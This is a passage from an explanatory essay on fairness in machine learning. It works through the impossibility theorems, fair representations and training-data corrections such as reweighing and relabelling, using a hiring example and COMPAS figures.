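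### Where the conflict comes from

Chouldechova showed that a gap of this kind follows from arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The model correctly accepts TPR × *pN* of them and wrongly accepts FPR × (1 − *p*)*N*. Among the people it accepts, the ratio of wrong decisions to right ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

FPR × (1 − *p*) / (TPR × *p*) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

and therefore

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

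If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates have to differ.

In the hiring example, we treat the employer's past decisions as the truth, so "qualified" means "hired". Suppose a model's PPV and TPR are both 0.8 for each sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Hired in the records (base rate) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Accepted by the model | 300 | 100 |
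| Accepted and hired in the records | 240 | 80 |
| PPV | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| TPR | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| FPR | 60 of 300 (20%) | 20 of 300 (6.7%) |

Predictive parity and equal opportunity both hold, but equalized odds fails because, among people the employer turned down, men are three times as likely as women to get a favourable decision from the model.

Every way of equalizing the false positive rates would make another measure unequal. The model could accept 40 more of the women the employer rejected, raising their false positive rate to 20%, but its PPV for women would then fall to 80 out of 140, or 57%. Alternatively, it could accept only 100 men, 80 of them correctly. Their false positive rate would then match the women's, but their true positive rate would drop to 27%, and no woman would be better off.

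The same arithmetic explains much of the COMPAS result. For all defendants, the program's PPV was 61.4% and its TPR was 62.6%. If it had achieved those figures for both black and white defendants, the false positive rate would still have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, because their base rates were 51% and 39%.

### A perfect predictor

Suppose a model predicts the employer's decisions perfectly, accepting only the 300 men and 100 women whom the employer hired. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero for both sexes, so it satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity. But it fails demographic parity because it accepts 50% of men and 25% of women.

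To equalise the acceptance rates without changing the total number accepted, the model would have to accept 240 men and 160 women. Even with perfect information, it would have to reject 60 men whom the employer hired and accept 60 women whom the employer rejected, so it would fail equalized odds.

Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity can rule out a perfectly accurate predictor, which they think can hardly be discriminatory. This objection is persuasive only if the labels are right. If the labels are a prejudiced employer's past decisions, a model that copies them perfectly would also satisfy equalized odds, whereas a test for demographic parity would at least show the gap in hiring rates between groups.

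### The impossibility theorems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that produce a score between 0 and 1. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups, which means that of the men who score 0.3, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for women and for every other score;
- balance for the positive class, which means that men and women who have the outcome receive the same average score;
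- balance for the negative class, which means the same for men and women who don't have it.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allows perfect prediction. The reason takes a few lines. Let *a* be the average score of people with the outcome and *b* the average score of people without it. In a calibrated group, the average score over everyone equals the base rate, so

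*p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

This gives *b* = 1 − *a* for men, with *p* = 0.5, and *b* = (1 − *a*)/3 for women, with *p* = 0.25. If *a* and *b* are the same for both sexes, both equations hold only when *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Chouldechova's theorem states that when base rates differ, a model that makes yes-or-no decisions and satisfies predictive parity can't also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Perfect prediction is again an exception, but the formula also permits a model that never accepts anyone wrongly, though few real models are that reliable. If such a model accepted 150 men and 50 women, half the men and half the women the employer had hired, its PPV would be 100%, its FPR zero and its TPR 50% for both sexes.

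Neither theorem depends on how the scores are calculated, so a better algorithm can help only by making fewer mistakes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the conflict to work on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s.

Matsui Smola and Smola also prove a stronger result. When base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of these three definitions, in the versions that apply to scores: demographic parity (both groups have the same distribution of scores), equalized odds (people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups), and predictive parity (each score means the same thing in both groups).

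Passing a longer checklist of fairness criteria still wouldn't prove that a system is fair. Each criterion on a typical list compares one average between the groups, but the groups' data can differ in unlimited ways. If the data differs at all, a system can pass any finite list and still fail some further comparison, even when the base rates are equal. That comparison could be trivial, such as the length of applicants' addresses, so this result doesn't show that every system is unfair in a way that matters.

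### Moving unfairness around

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how much unfairness is left when a system can't satisfy everything. They assume a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. In the hiring example, their equation is

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (men's share of the hired − men's share of the rejected)

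Imbalance is the gap in average scores between men and women with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the gap in outcomes between men and women with the same score. Each is a weighted sum of these gaps, with the most weight on outcomes or scores that many men and many women share.

Men were 75% of the people hired and 50% of those rejected, so the last factor is 0.25. The simplest model from the start, which gave every man 0.5 and every woman 0.25, has a mean squared error of 0.225, so its total is about 0.056, all of which is imbalance. If the developer applies a fairness penalty so strong that everyone scores 0.4, the imbalance disappears, but a score of 0.4 now means a 50% hiring rate for men and 25% for women. The error rises to 0.24 and the total to 0.06, all of which is miscalibration.

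Elzayn and Goldin tested existing fairness methods on the COMPAS data and found that methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another. Total unfairness grew as accuracy fell, and making the model more accurate reduced it. This is a strong reason to collect better information about applicants before adjusting their scores.

The equation has limits, some of which Elzayn and Goldin point out. Unfairness to women in one place can cancel unfairness to men in another, so the total may be low even when both are present. The result is also looser for outcomes with more than two values, such as a performance rating, and in special cases the conflict disappears. Because accuracy here means agreement with the labels, a system that exactly reproduces a prejudiced employer's decisions has a total of zero.

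### Is approximate fairness good enough?

Few people would insist on exactly equal rates. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, allowed gaps of up to five percentage points in the false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV. They found many combinations of these three measures that met all three limits when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

The hiring gap is 25 points, but a selective and fairly accurate model could still keep the gaps in TPR, PPV and FPR below five points. Suppose it accepted 174 men, 150 of them correctly, and 60 women, 50 of them correctly. Its TPR would be 50% for both sexes, its PPV 86% for men and 83% for women, and its FPR 8% for men and 3.3% for women. However, the men's FPR would be more than twice the women's, and the model would accept 29% of men and 15% of women, far from demographic parity. It would also reject half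 of the people the employer hired.

Bell and colleagues tested their idea on five real data sets. For employment in New York, where the rates for men and women differed by 4.4 points, they could meet the limits no matter how many people they selected. For diabetes, with a gap of 45 points between women and men, they could meet them only when they selected between 5% and 10% of patients. For a Ukrainian school test in German, with a gap of 18 points between rural and urban pupils, they found no solution.

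These experiments show less than they might seem to, because the researchers' program knew the true outcomes when it searched for a set of people that met the limits. A model that has to predict the outcomes from ordinary features may not find such a set. Kleinberg and colleagues had also proved that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, either the groups' base rates must come close to equal or prediction must come close to perfect. Bell and colleagues' results are compatible with this proof because they allowed gaps of five points, which is fairly generous.

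*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a weaker form of calibration that is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues for keeping conflicting measures side by side because they capture different concerns. Keeping several measures is sensible for monitoring, but an employer still needs a rule for deciding whom to interview.

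*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. It shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule. For example, more women might train for a job if they expected a fair chance of getting it. Chouldechova's formula still applies, so a model that sometimes accepts people wrongly can meet both definitions only if the base rates become equal, and that can't help someone who applies this year.

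Approximate fairness is probably the most useful option for a developer whose groups have similar base rates. Someone still has to set the tolerance and, when base rates are far apart, choose between criteria.

### Does fairness require every criterion?

Some philosophers think the conflict matters less than it seems, because most of the criteria aren't necessary for fairness. Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that only one of the usual statistical measures, calibration within groups, is necessary. In Hedden's example, people in two rooms each have a coin, and a program predicts whether each coin will land heads.

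In a version with round numbers, each coin has its true chance of heads printed on it, and the program reads the number. In room A, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In room B, the chances are 60% and 40%, so the base rate is 50% in both rooms. If the program predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%, its false positive rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. Its predictions of heads are right 90% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. Yet nobody in room B has an obvious complaint, because the program used the best possible information about every coin.

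This is a convincing argument that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. It is less helpful for judging hiring software, which has no access to anyone's true chances. If such software makes more mistakes about women, the developer may have collected poorer data on them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a similar reply to Hedden, that the argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems today. In a proposal described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without an unreasonable loss of accuracy for others.

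Calibration also allows very crude models. The simplest hiring model is perfectly calibrated, although it ignores everything about an applicant except sex. Accepting Hedden's argument doesn't mean endorsing this model, because he claims only that calibration is necessary, not that it is enough. But a developer who accepts the argument still needs another way to tell a good calibrated model from a bad one.

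When the balance of false positives and false negatives differs between groups, Deborah Hellman sees a sign of possible unfairness that calls for investigation. That seems the best way to read the COMPAS figures. They were good reason to ask why so many black defendants had wrongly received a higher-risk label, but they weren't enough to establish whether the program was unfair.

### Can the costs of errors settle the choice?

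Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness and asks instead whether decision makers give equal weight to the risks and costs of error for each group. In hiring, suppose that accepting an unqualified person costs *c*, and rejecting a qualified one costs *d*. For an applicant whose chance of being qualified is *s*, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *s*)*c* and rejecting has an expected cost of *sd*. Accepting is therefore better when

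*s* > *c*/(*c* + *d*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If rejecting a good applicant is three times as bad, it is 0.25.

This method makes explicit a judgment about how bad each type of error is. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone high risk. At a ratio of 2.6, a court would treat everyone with a risk above 28% as high risk. At 15, the cut-off would be about 6%, and nearly every defendant in Broward County would probably exceed it.

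It also takes account of what happens after the prediction. A false positive is much worse if it leads to jail than if it leads to an offer of help. The same mistake can also harm one group more than another. For example, an unnecessary demand for bail hurts a family with no savings more than a family with savings. Long would set different cut-offs for groups when the harm differs. In hiring, separate cut-offs for men and women could break equality law.

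The statistician Sharad Goel prefers to treat people with similar risks alike. According to the abstract in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. Using the same risk cut-off for everyone is easy to explain and seldom raises the legal problem, but error rates will differ whenever the groups' risks differ. This approach also depends on accurate risk scores, and the scores will be inaccurate if the labels are biased.

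Weighing the harms of different errors can settle the choice only once someone has decided how much each harm counts, and the people affected will disagree about that. A bad hire harms the employer, while a wrongful rejection mostly harms the applicant. An employer that counts only its own losses will set the cut-off too high from the applicant's point of view, even if it applies the same cut-off to everybody.

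## Can data be made unbiased before anyone has chosen a criterion?

A rule about training data applies before there is a model whose decisions can be tested against a fairness criterion. Removing bias from the data first and choosing a criterion later is difficult because "unbiased data" has at least three meanings: an accurate record of the world, equal numbers from each group, or a record of how the world would look without past injustice.

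### Three targets for the same records

The table shows what each meaning would require of the employer's 1,000 records. A positive label means "hired" in the first row and "qualified" in the second.

| Meaning of "unbiased" | Men | Women | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate record of whom the employer hired | 600 | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Accurate record of who was qualified | 600 | 400 | 300 | 100, 150 or 200 |
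| Equal numbers of men and women | 400 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| No past injustice, if injustice caused the whole gap | 600 | 400 | 300 | 200 |

The employer already has an accurate record of its hiring. It would have to find out whether it rejected none, a third or half of the qualified women to have an accurate record of qualifications too. Deleting 200 men at random would leave equal numbers of men and women, but the gap in hiring rates would remain.

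To fill in the bottom row, somebody has to decide which past injustices to undo and guess what would have happened without them. Women might have been qualified at the same rate as men, which would mean 200 positive labels. More women might also have applied. If 600 had, the record should contain 600 women, 300 of them with positive labels.

These targets can conflict. Suppose the employer changes the labels of 100 rejected women to positive, so that 50% of each sex has a positive label. If the employer had rejected half of the qualified women, and those are the 100 it relabels, the labels now correctly show who was qualified. If it had hired every qualified applicant, the same change makes 100 correct labels wrong.

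### The assumptions behind a correction

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces such conflicts to assumptions that people rarely state. It separates the qualities a decision should depend on (the "construct space") from what someone can record about those qualities (the "observed space") and from the decisions themselves (the "decision space"). In hiring, knowledge of the job is in the construct space. An employer can't see it directly and looks instead at something in the observed space, such as years of experience.

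One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records are accurate, so any two people differ on paper by almost exactly as much as they differ in reality. The other, "we're all equal", is that the groups have almost the same spread of the qualities that matter, so a large gap in the records must come from how society produced or measured them. Friedler and colleagues cite research on the SAT, an American college entrance test, as an example of measurement that distorts one group's results. The research found that some verbal questions worked differently for African American students, which casts doubt on their scores as a measure of ability.

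Each assumption supports its own kind of correction. If records closely reflect the people they describe (the "what you see is what you get" assumption), a system that treats similar records similarly will also treat similar people similarly. For example, if the records misstate the difference between two people by at most 0.01 and the system adds at most another 0.01, their outcomes will differ by at most their real difference plus 0.02. This guarantee is possible for scores but not for yes-or-no decisions, because any cut-off separates some people who are almost identical.

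If we're all equal, a system that gives both groups nearly the same spread of outcomes doesn't discriminate, because groups that were alike before the decision remain alike after it. Either approach does harm if its assumption is wrong. Equalising outcomes when the record is accurate means treating similar people differently, and following a distorted record passes the distortion on.

The hiring records are compatible with either assumption. A quarter of the women were qualified if what you see is what you get, but half were if we're all equal. Both assumptions can't be true, because accurate records of equal groups would show no gap. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) notes that the two contradict each other whenever the records show a gap.

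But both can be false. If the employer rejected a third of the qualified women, 150 women were qualified. Leaving the records alone would then mislabel 50 qualified women, and raising the women's rate to 50% would mislabel 50 unqualified women. Friedler and colleagues allow for cases like this, in which bias widens a real difference, but neither of their guarantees covers them.

More evidence could help. The employer might give a random selection of applicants a trial and see how they do, although it would have to assume that supervisors rated them accurately. Sometimes the evidence is unavailable. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that true reoffending rates are usually impossible to measure, and that arrest records misstate them when police are more likely to arrest one group for the same crime.

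Friedler and colleagues point out that someone can accept that groups differ in achievement today and still want decisions to treat them as equal, because the differences come from things people couldn't control, such as the quality of their local school. This version of "we're all equal" is a moral view, so even perfect evidence wouldn't settle it, though the mathematics is the same as for the factual claim that groups are equal. Drawing on the economist John Roemer, Friedler and colleagues suggest that much depends on when society should level the playing field. A firm that needs an accountant next week has reason to look at present skill, while a training scheme for school leavers has more reason to look at potential.

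In a 2021 version of *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, Friedler and colleagues argue that a developer who accepts training data as given is also making a value judgment, that the data is free of structural bias and that repeating its pattern would be just.

### The hope of cleaning data once

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) proposed that an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, convert raw data into a new form, called a data representation. This would hide who belonged to a protected group and keep as much other information as possible. Companies would receive only this version. Zemel and colleagues hoped it would "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier", whatever the company wanted to predict.

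Their method describes each person by a set of typical profiles, called prototypes, and gives the probability that the person belongs to each. Training chooses the prototypes to make this total as small as possible:

*L* = *A*<sub>z</sub>*L*<sub>z</sub> + *A*<sub>x</sub>*L*<sub>x</sub> + *A*<sub>y</sub>*L*<sub>y</sub>

*L*<sub>z</sub> measures how far the groups differ in their use of the prototypes, *L*<sub>x</sub> how much of the original information is lost, and *L*<sub>y</sub> how badly the prototypes predict the outcome. The three *A*s are weights that the designer sets. When *L*<sub>z</sub> is zero,

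P(prototype *k* | man) = P(prototype *k* | woman), for every *k*

Suppose there are two prototypes, "experienced" and "beginner", and 60% of men and 60% of women belong to "experienced". If a company gives experienced people a score of 0.8 and beginners 0.1, the average is 0.52 for both sexes. Any other pair of scores would also produce equal averages, so the company couldn't favour men overall.

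Zemel and colleagues tried this on US census data covering 45,222 people. They built a representation that hid gender and predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, then used it to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than in a model that used the original features, and the gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller.

This is a good result, but the new task used the same census data. The designers had also already chosen a criterion, because equal use of the prototypes is a form of demographic parity. They acknowledged that this is a problem when the outcome really differs between groups. Madras, Creager and colleagues later made the choice explicit in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), which trains the representation towards a different objective depending on whether the designer wants demographic parity, equalized odds or equal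 opportunity.

Security is also a problem. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that a later user with a more powerful model than the designer's may be able to recover the hidden attribute. A regulator that certified the data as fair could then be wrong without knowing it.

### Why cleaned data can fail with new applicants

*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proved that no representation can do everything Zemel and colleagues hoped for. The paper mostly considers a strict test, in which every decision rule anyone could build from the representation must be fair. Only a representation that passes this test would protect people from a user who wants to discriminate.

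They show that the only rules that satisfy demographic parity in every population are to accept everyone or to accept nobody. Any other rule accepts someone of one sex and rejects someone of the other. If it doesn't accept some man and reject some woman, then it either accepts no men or rejects no women, and in both cases it must accept some woman and reject some man. In a population where half the people are just like the accepted person and half are just like the rejected one, the rule accepts all of one sex and none of the other, which violates demographic parity.

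Any representation that can tell at least two people apart allows a decision rule that violates demographic parity for some set of applicants. No useful representation can therefore guarantee demographic parity for every possible set of applicants.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the practical problem with the example of a bank. The designer's data covers 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, but a local branch has 80 applicants from the smaller group and 37 from the larger. They argue that fairness at the branch depends on the ratio of 80 to 37, which the designer never saw.

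The ratio of one group to the other doesn't matter by itself, because demographic parity compares approval rates. A branch that approved 30% of each group would satisfy it whatever the size of the groups. But the local applicants may differ from the people in the data in other ways. Suppose the representation sorts people into "lower risk" and "higher risk", and half of each group in the data falls into each category. If 60 of the branch's 80 applicants from one group are lower risk, but only 12 of the 37 from the other, then a rule that approves lower-risk applicants accepts 75% of the first group and 32% of the second. The same representation therefore no longer guarantees demographic parity at that branch.

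The proof uses an extreme population that no real bank would face. In *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, Lechner and Ben-David (2022) expect ordinary changes in the applicants to affect fairness too, but the theorem doesn't show by how much. A bank whose applicants closely resemble the designer's data may see only a small gap.

### One representation for two jobs

Equalized odds is harder to guarantee because it depends on who is qualified, which varies from task to task. Suppose the 1,000 applicants could work in an office or a warehouse, and 300 men and 100 women suit the office job. Lechner and colleagues proved that no representation can both allow a perfect model for each job and make every rule satisfy equalized odds for both jobs. The exceptions are when men and women are qualified at equal rates for both jobs, or when the two jobs suit exactly the same people.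 Lechner and Ben-David later added another exception, when every applicant suits exactly one of the two jobs.

Their proof begins by supposing that such a representation exists. The perfect warehouse model is one of the rules it allows, so that model must satisfy equalized odds even when used to fill the office job. The perfect office model must likewise satisfy equalized odds when used for the warehouse. So, of the people the warehouse model accepts, the same share of men and women must suit the office job, which is predictive parity. The warehouse model would therefore satisfy both criteria as a predictor of who suits the office job. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that this is possible only if base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect.

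Suppose the warehouse job suits half of each sex, regardless of whether they suit the office job. If a manager uses the perfect office model to hire for the warehouse, it accepts 150 of the 300 suitable men and 50 of the 200 suitable women, giving true positive rates of 50% for men and 25% for women. To prevent this difference, the designer would have to remove the information that makes the office model accurate.

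An honest warehouse manager would use the perfect warehouse model, which satisfies equalized odds, so the theorem doesn't show that accurate models will be unfair. It matters most when the data's supplier can't trust the users, or when users carelessly apply a model built for another purpose.

Unless base rates are equal, predictive parity can't pass the strict test even for a single job, because a user can always accept everyone, however the designer has cleaned the data. In the hiring records, accepting everyone would be right for 50% of the men and 25% of the women.

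### Does dropping a feature help?

Guidelines such as Japan's often tell developers to leave out features that could lead to discrimination. Lechner and colleagues proved that nobody can tell from a feature alone whether leaving it out makes a model fairer.

Dropping a feature such as a training certificate can make a model less fair by equalized odds. Suppose we treat the employer's past decisions as the truth, and by that standard 300 men and 300 women were unqualified. Suppose also that, without the certificate, 30 of the unqualified men look the same as a larger number of qualified applicants. A model that aims only for accuracy will accept the whole group. If it makes no other mistakes, its false positive rate is 10% for men and zero for women. If the certificate would identify those 30 men, a model that used it could reject them, and the rate would be zero for both.

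Now suppose the other features are less informative, so that 30 unqualified women also look qualified and the certificate doesn't help identify them. With the certificate, the false positive rate is zero for men and 10% for women. Without it, the rate is 10% for both. Dropping the certificate now makes the model satisfy equalized odds, but it adds 30 mistakes about men and corrects none about women.

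The effect of dropping a feature also depends on what the user wants. Someone who intends to discriminate can never do more harm with fewer features, so dropping one either helps or makes no difference. Someone who wants a fair and accurate rule can ignore an unhelpful feature, so dropping one can only take away options. If the user cares only about accuracy, as in the certificate example, dropping a feature can help or do harm.

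Features that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose half of the men have both a driving licence and a first-aid certificate, and the other half have neither. Half of the women have only a licence, and the other half have only a certificate. Half of each sex therefore has a licence and half has a certificate, so neither feature alone helps to predict a person's sex. The two together always reveal it, and an employer could use them to accept every man and reject every woman. Lechner and colleagues use an eight-person example with this structure.

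### What a designer can still guarantee

These theorems don't rule out narrower guarantees. Lechner and colleagues accept that a designer who knows the population can guarantee demographic parity. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) show in *Fair Representation* that approximate guarantees are also possible for other criteria, even if the designer doesn't know the task, as long as the population stays the same.

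They describe a representation by two numbers. The first, *α*, limits the difference between the shares of men and women that any rule could accept, so it also limits the demographic parity gap. The second, *β*, limits how far the representation falls short of allowing perfect prediction of the outcome. If both are small, the gaps in seven fairness measures, including equal opportunity and equalized odds, are small too.

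When base rates differ, *α* and *β* can't both be zero. In the hiring data, a representation that hid sex completely would force a model to accept equal shares of men and women. At best, it would accept the 300 men the employer hired and 200 women, 100 of whom the employer hired. It would then wrongly accept 100 of the 600 people the employer rejected. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of qualified people it accepts and the share of unqualified people it rejects, would be about 92%. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, had already derived a general trade-off between demographic parity and accuracy.

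Shen and colleagues tested their method on census data without specifying that the later task would be to predict income. The table compares the resulting representation with one that simply kept as much information as possible.

| | Ordinary representation | Fairer representation | Largest gap the theory allows for the fairer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy in predicting gender | 84.6% | 57.3% | – |
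| Balanced accuracy in predicting income | 81.1% | 68.1% | – |
| Demographic parity gap | 17.7 points | 2.9 points | 14.6 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 9.6 points | 3.8 points | 100 points |

Both gaps shrank, but accuracy fell sharply. The guarantee for equal opportunity is worthless because its limit is at least 100 points, and no gap can exceed 100. Shen and colleagues concede that some of their guarantees aren't very useful. The guarantees were much tighter for a set of images in which the protected attribute, an object's colour, had no connection with the features to be predicted, but this is seldom true of the data people want to clean.

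Shen and colleagues also argue that the tasks their guarantees cover poorly are less important, because nobody is likely to deploy a model that predicts badly. This seems optimistic, since American courts have used COMPAS, whose higher-risk labels were right only about 61% of the time in Broward County.

Other researchers make narrower promises. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) adds random noise to the representation, which makes hidden information harder to recover, even for models unlike those the designer tested. Its guarantee covers all future tasks, but only for a criterion that someone has chosen in advance. In *Learning fair and transferable representations with theoretical guarantees*, Oneto, Donini and colleagues choose demographic parity and rely on similarities between tasks to reuse one representation.

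### What a guideline can reasonably ask for

No supplier can guarantee unbiased data for general use, even if a guideline requires it. Japan's instruction to providers to "guarantee fairness of data" has this problem if it covers every later use. To comply, a supplier would have to choose a criterion, a population and usually a task on its customers' behalf, and the customers might not know what it had chosen.

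A supplier can still improve data for general use without choosing a fairness criterion. It can remove duplicate records, correct mistyped postcodes and add a missing branch office. It can also check labels, once it has stated what they mean. These steps make the data more accurate, but they don't determine whether the gap between men and women should be there.

Lechner and Ben-David recommend that anyone who claims a representation is fair specify which tasks and populations the claim covers. A guideline could apply the same rule to data sets. Suppliers would state who is in the data, what the label measures, how they explain any gap between groups, and which fairness criterion they used. Buyers would then test the data on their own applicants, because suppliers can't know who will apply.

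Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is more specific than a general demand for unbiased data, because it ties the data to a purpose and a population. But it doesn't specify a fairness criterion, so a provider could comply and still not know how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

A useful claim about the hiring records might be that a model trained on them accepted men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other among last year's applicants for office jobs in Berlin. An employer in Lisbon could check whether its own applicants were similar, and an employer that cared more about equal opportunity would know that nobody had tested for it.

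## Which corrections of training data work, and what do they cost?

The main ways to correct a table of training data are to collect more records, resample the existing ones, give some records more weight, change labels, or remove proxies. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the data, because a method that repairs underrepresentation can leave label bias untouched.

### How each method changes the records

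Collecting more data from the same hiring process will not close the gap in hiring rates, even if the employer adds records of 200 women so that the data include equal numbers of men and women.

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes the other methods. They call data unbiased when the label is statistically independent of the protected attribute, meaning that the same share of men and women have the favourable label. The employer hired 40% of all applicants, so the target is 240 of the 600 men and 160 of the 400 women.

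Relabelling gets there by changing outcomes. The number of labels to change in each group is

gap × men × women / total = 0.25 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 60

A preliminary model ranks the applicants. The 60 rejected women with the highest scores become "hired", and the 60 hired men with the lowest scores become "rejected". Relabeling borderline cases limits the loss of accuracy, and Kamiran and Calders think discrimination is most likely to have changed the outcomes of these applicants. That is plausible, but the preliminary model learned from the same records. If it learned to give lower scores for career breaks, a qualified woman who took one will rank low and stay labeled "rejected".

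Resampling leaves the labels alone. The developer drops 60 hired men and 60 rejected women, and duplicates 60 rejected men and 60 hired women.

Reweighing keeps every record and every label, but changes how much each record counts in training:

weight = number of records expected if sex and hiring were independent / actual number

| | Actual records | Expected records | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
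| Hired men | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| Rejected men | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |
| Hired women | 100 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Rejected women | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |

With these weights, both groups have a hiring rate of 40%, and a model that scores each sex separately will give everyone 0.4.

Removing proxies means dropping the protected attribute and the features most closely correlated with it. Dropping only the protected attribute is unreliable. When Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree to predict high incomes from US census data, the gap between men and women in favourable predictions was 16.5 percentage points with the sex column and 16.7 without it. In Dutch census data on occupations, dropping the column cut the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9.

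A developer can also alter proxies instead of deleting them. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) describes a method that adjusts each feature until its values are distributed similarly in both groups. For example, it might replace years of experience with a person's rank among applicants of the same sex. The version tested in the paper also alters new applicants' data, so an employer would need to know each applicant's sex when making a decision.

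*Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping all the variables, including sensitive ones. A model with all the variables may be more fair, equally fair or less fair than one with some removed, and the paper concludes that the full model is usually preferable because it is at least as fair in two of these three cases. This argument is weak because counting the possible cases doesn't show how often each one occurs.

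### What reweighing takes for granted

Reweighing aims at demographic parity, whatever caused the gap between the groups. In all three histories of the employer's records, the corrected rate is 40% for both men and women. In those histories, 50% of the men were qualified, and 50%, 25% or 37.5% of the women, so the corrected rates don't match the true ones in any of them. Even when men and women were equally qualified, the corrected rate is ten points too low for both, because reweighing keeps the total number of favourable labels the same. Kamiran and Calders defend keeping this total fixed in cases such as loans and university places, where the number of favourable decisions is limited.

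The method can also create a difference where there was none. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, the employer hired 70% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of sex, and most of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. If a developer applies the weights above, the hiring rate for that job in the weighted data becomes 33% for women and 14% for men. A model that sees both job and sex will then favour women over men who applied for the same job. The developer could avoid this by calculating separate weights for each job, but would first have to decide that the choice of job is a legitimate reason for the overall gap.

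If the employer did reject qualified women, reweighing gives more influence to the records of the women it hired, but doesn't identify those it wrongly rejected. Reweighing helps if the two groups resemble each other. If the employer rejected qualified women who had taken career breaks and hired those who had not, the model won't learn from the hired women's records that applicants with career breaks can be qualified, even if those records are heavily weighted.

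### Missing people and wrong labels

The most detailed comparison of underrepresentation and label bias comes from Ceccon and colleagues, who added each kind of bias to existing data and measured the effect. They used five tabular data sets and two sets of medical images, and trained the model ten times for each experiment. They added bias only to the data used to develop the models, not to the test data.

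The researchers created underrepresentation by removing members of the disadvantaged group at random, in some cases all of them. They created label bias by changing some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. The table shows the resulting equal opportunity gap, which is positive when the advantaged group does better. The figures are averages for logistic regression (a simple statistical model) on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images.

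| Data and groups compared | No added bias | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes), by gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, by marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime rates of US communities, by ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
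| Folktables (US employment), by ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German credit, by age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chest X-rays, by gender | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Skin conditions, by skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing 80% of the women from the Adult data barely changed the gap, while flipping 20% of their favourable labels more than doubled it. The gap grew that much only when the researchers removed all the women. In two of the comparisons, Adult by marital status and the crime data, removing the whole group shrank the gap.

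The hiring records show why the two kinds of bias have such different effects. If someone deletes the records of 320 of the 400 women at random, about 20 of the remaining 80 will be labelled "hired". The rate is still about 25%, so a model that scores each sex separately will give women about the same score as before, although the score is less reliable with so few records. If someone instead changes the labels of 20 of the 100 hired women to "not hired", the rate falls to 20%. The model's score for women falls too, and adding more records with the same fault would not raise it.

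### Why proxies make label bias worse

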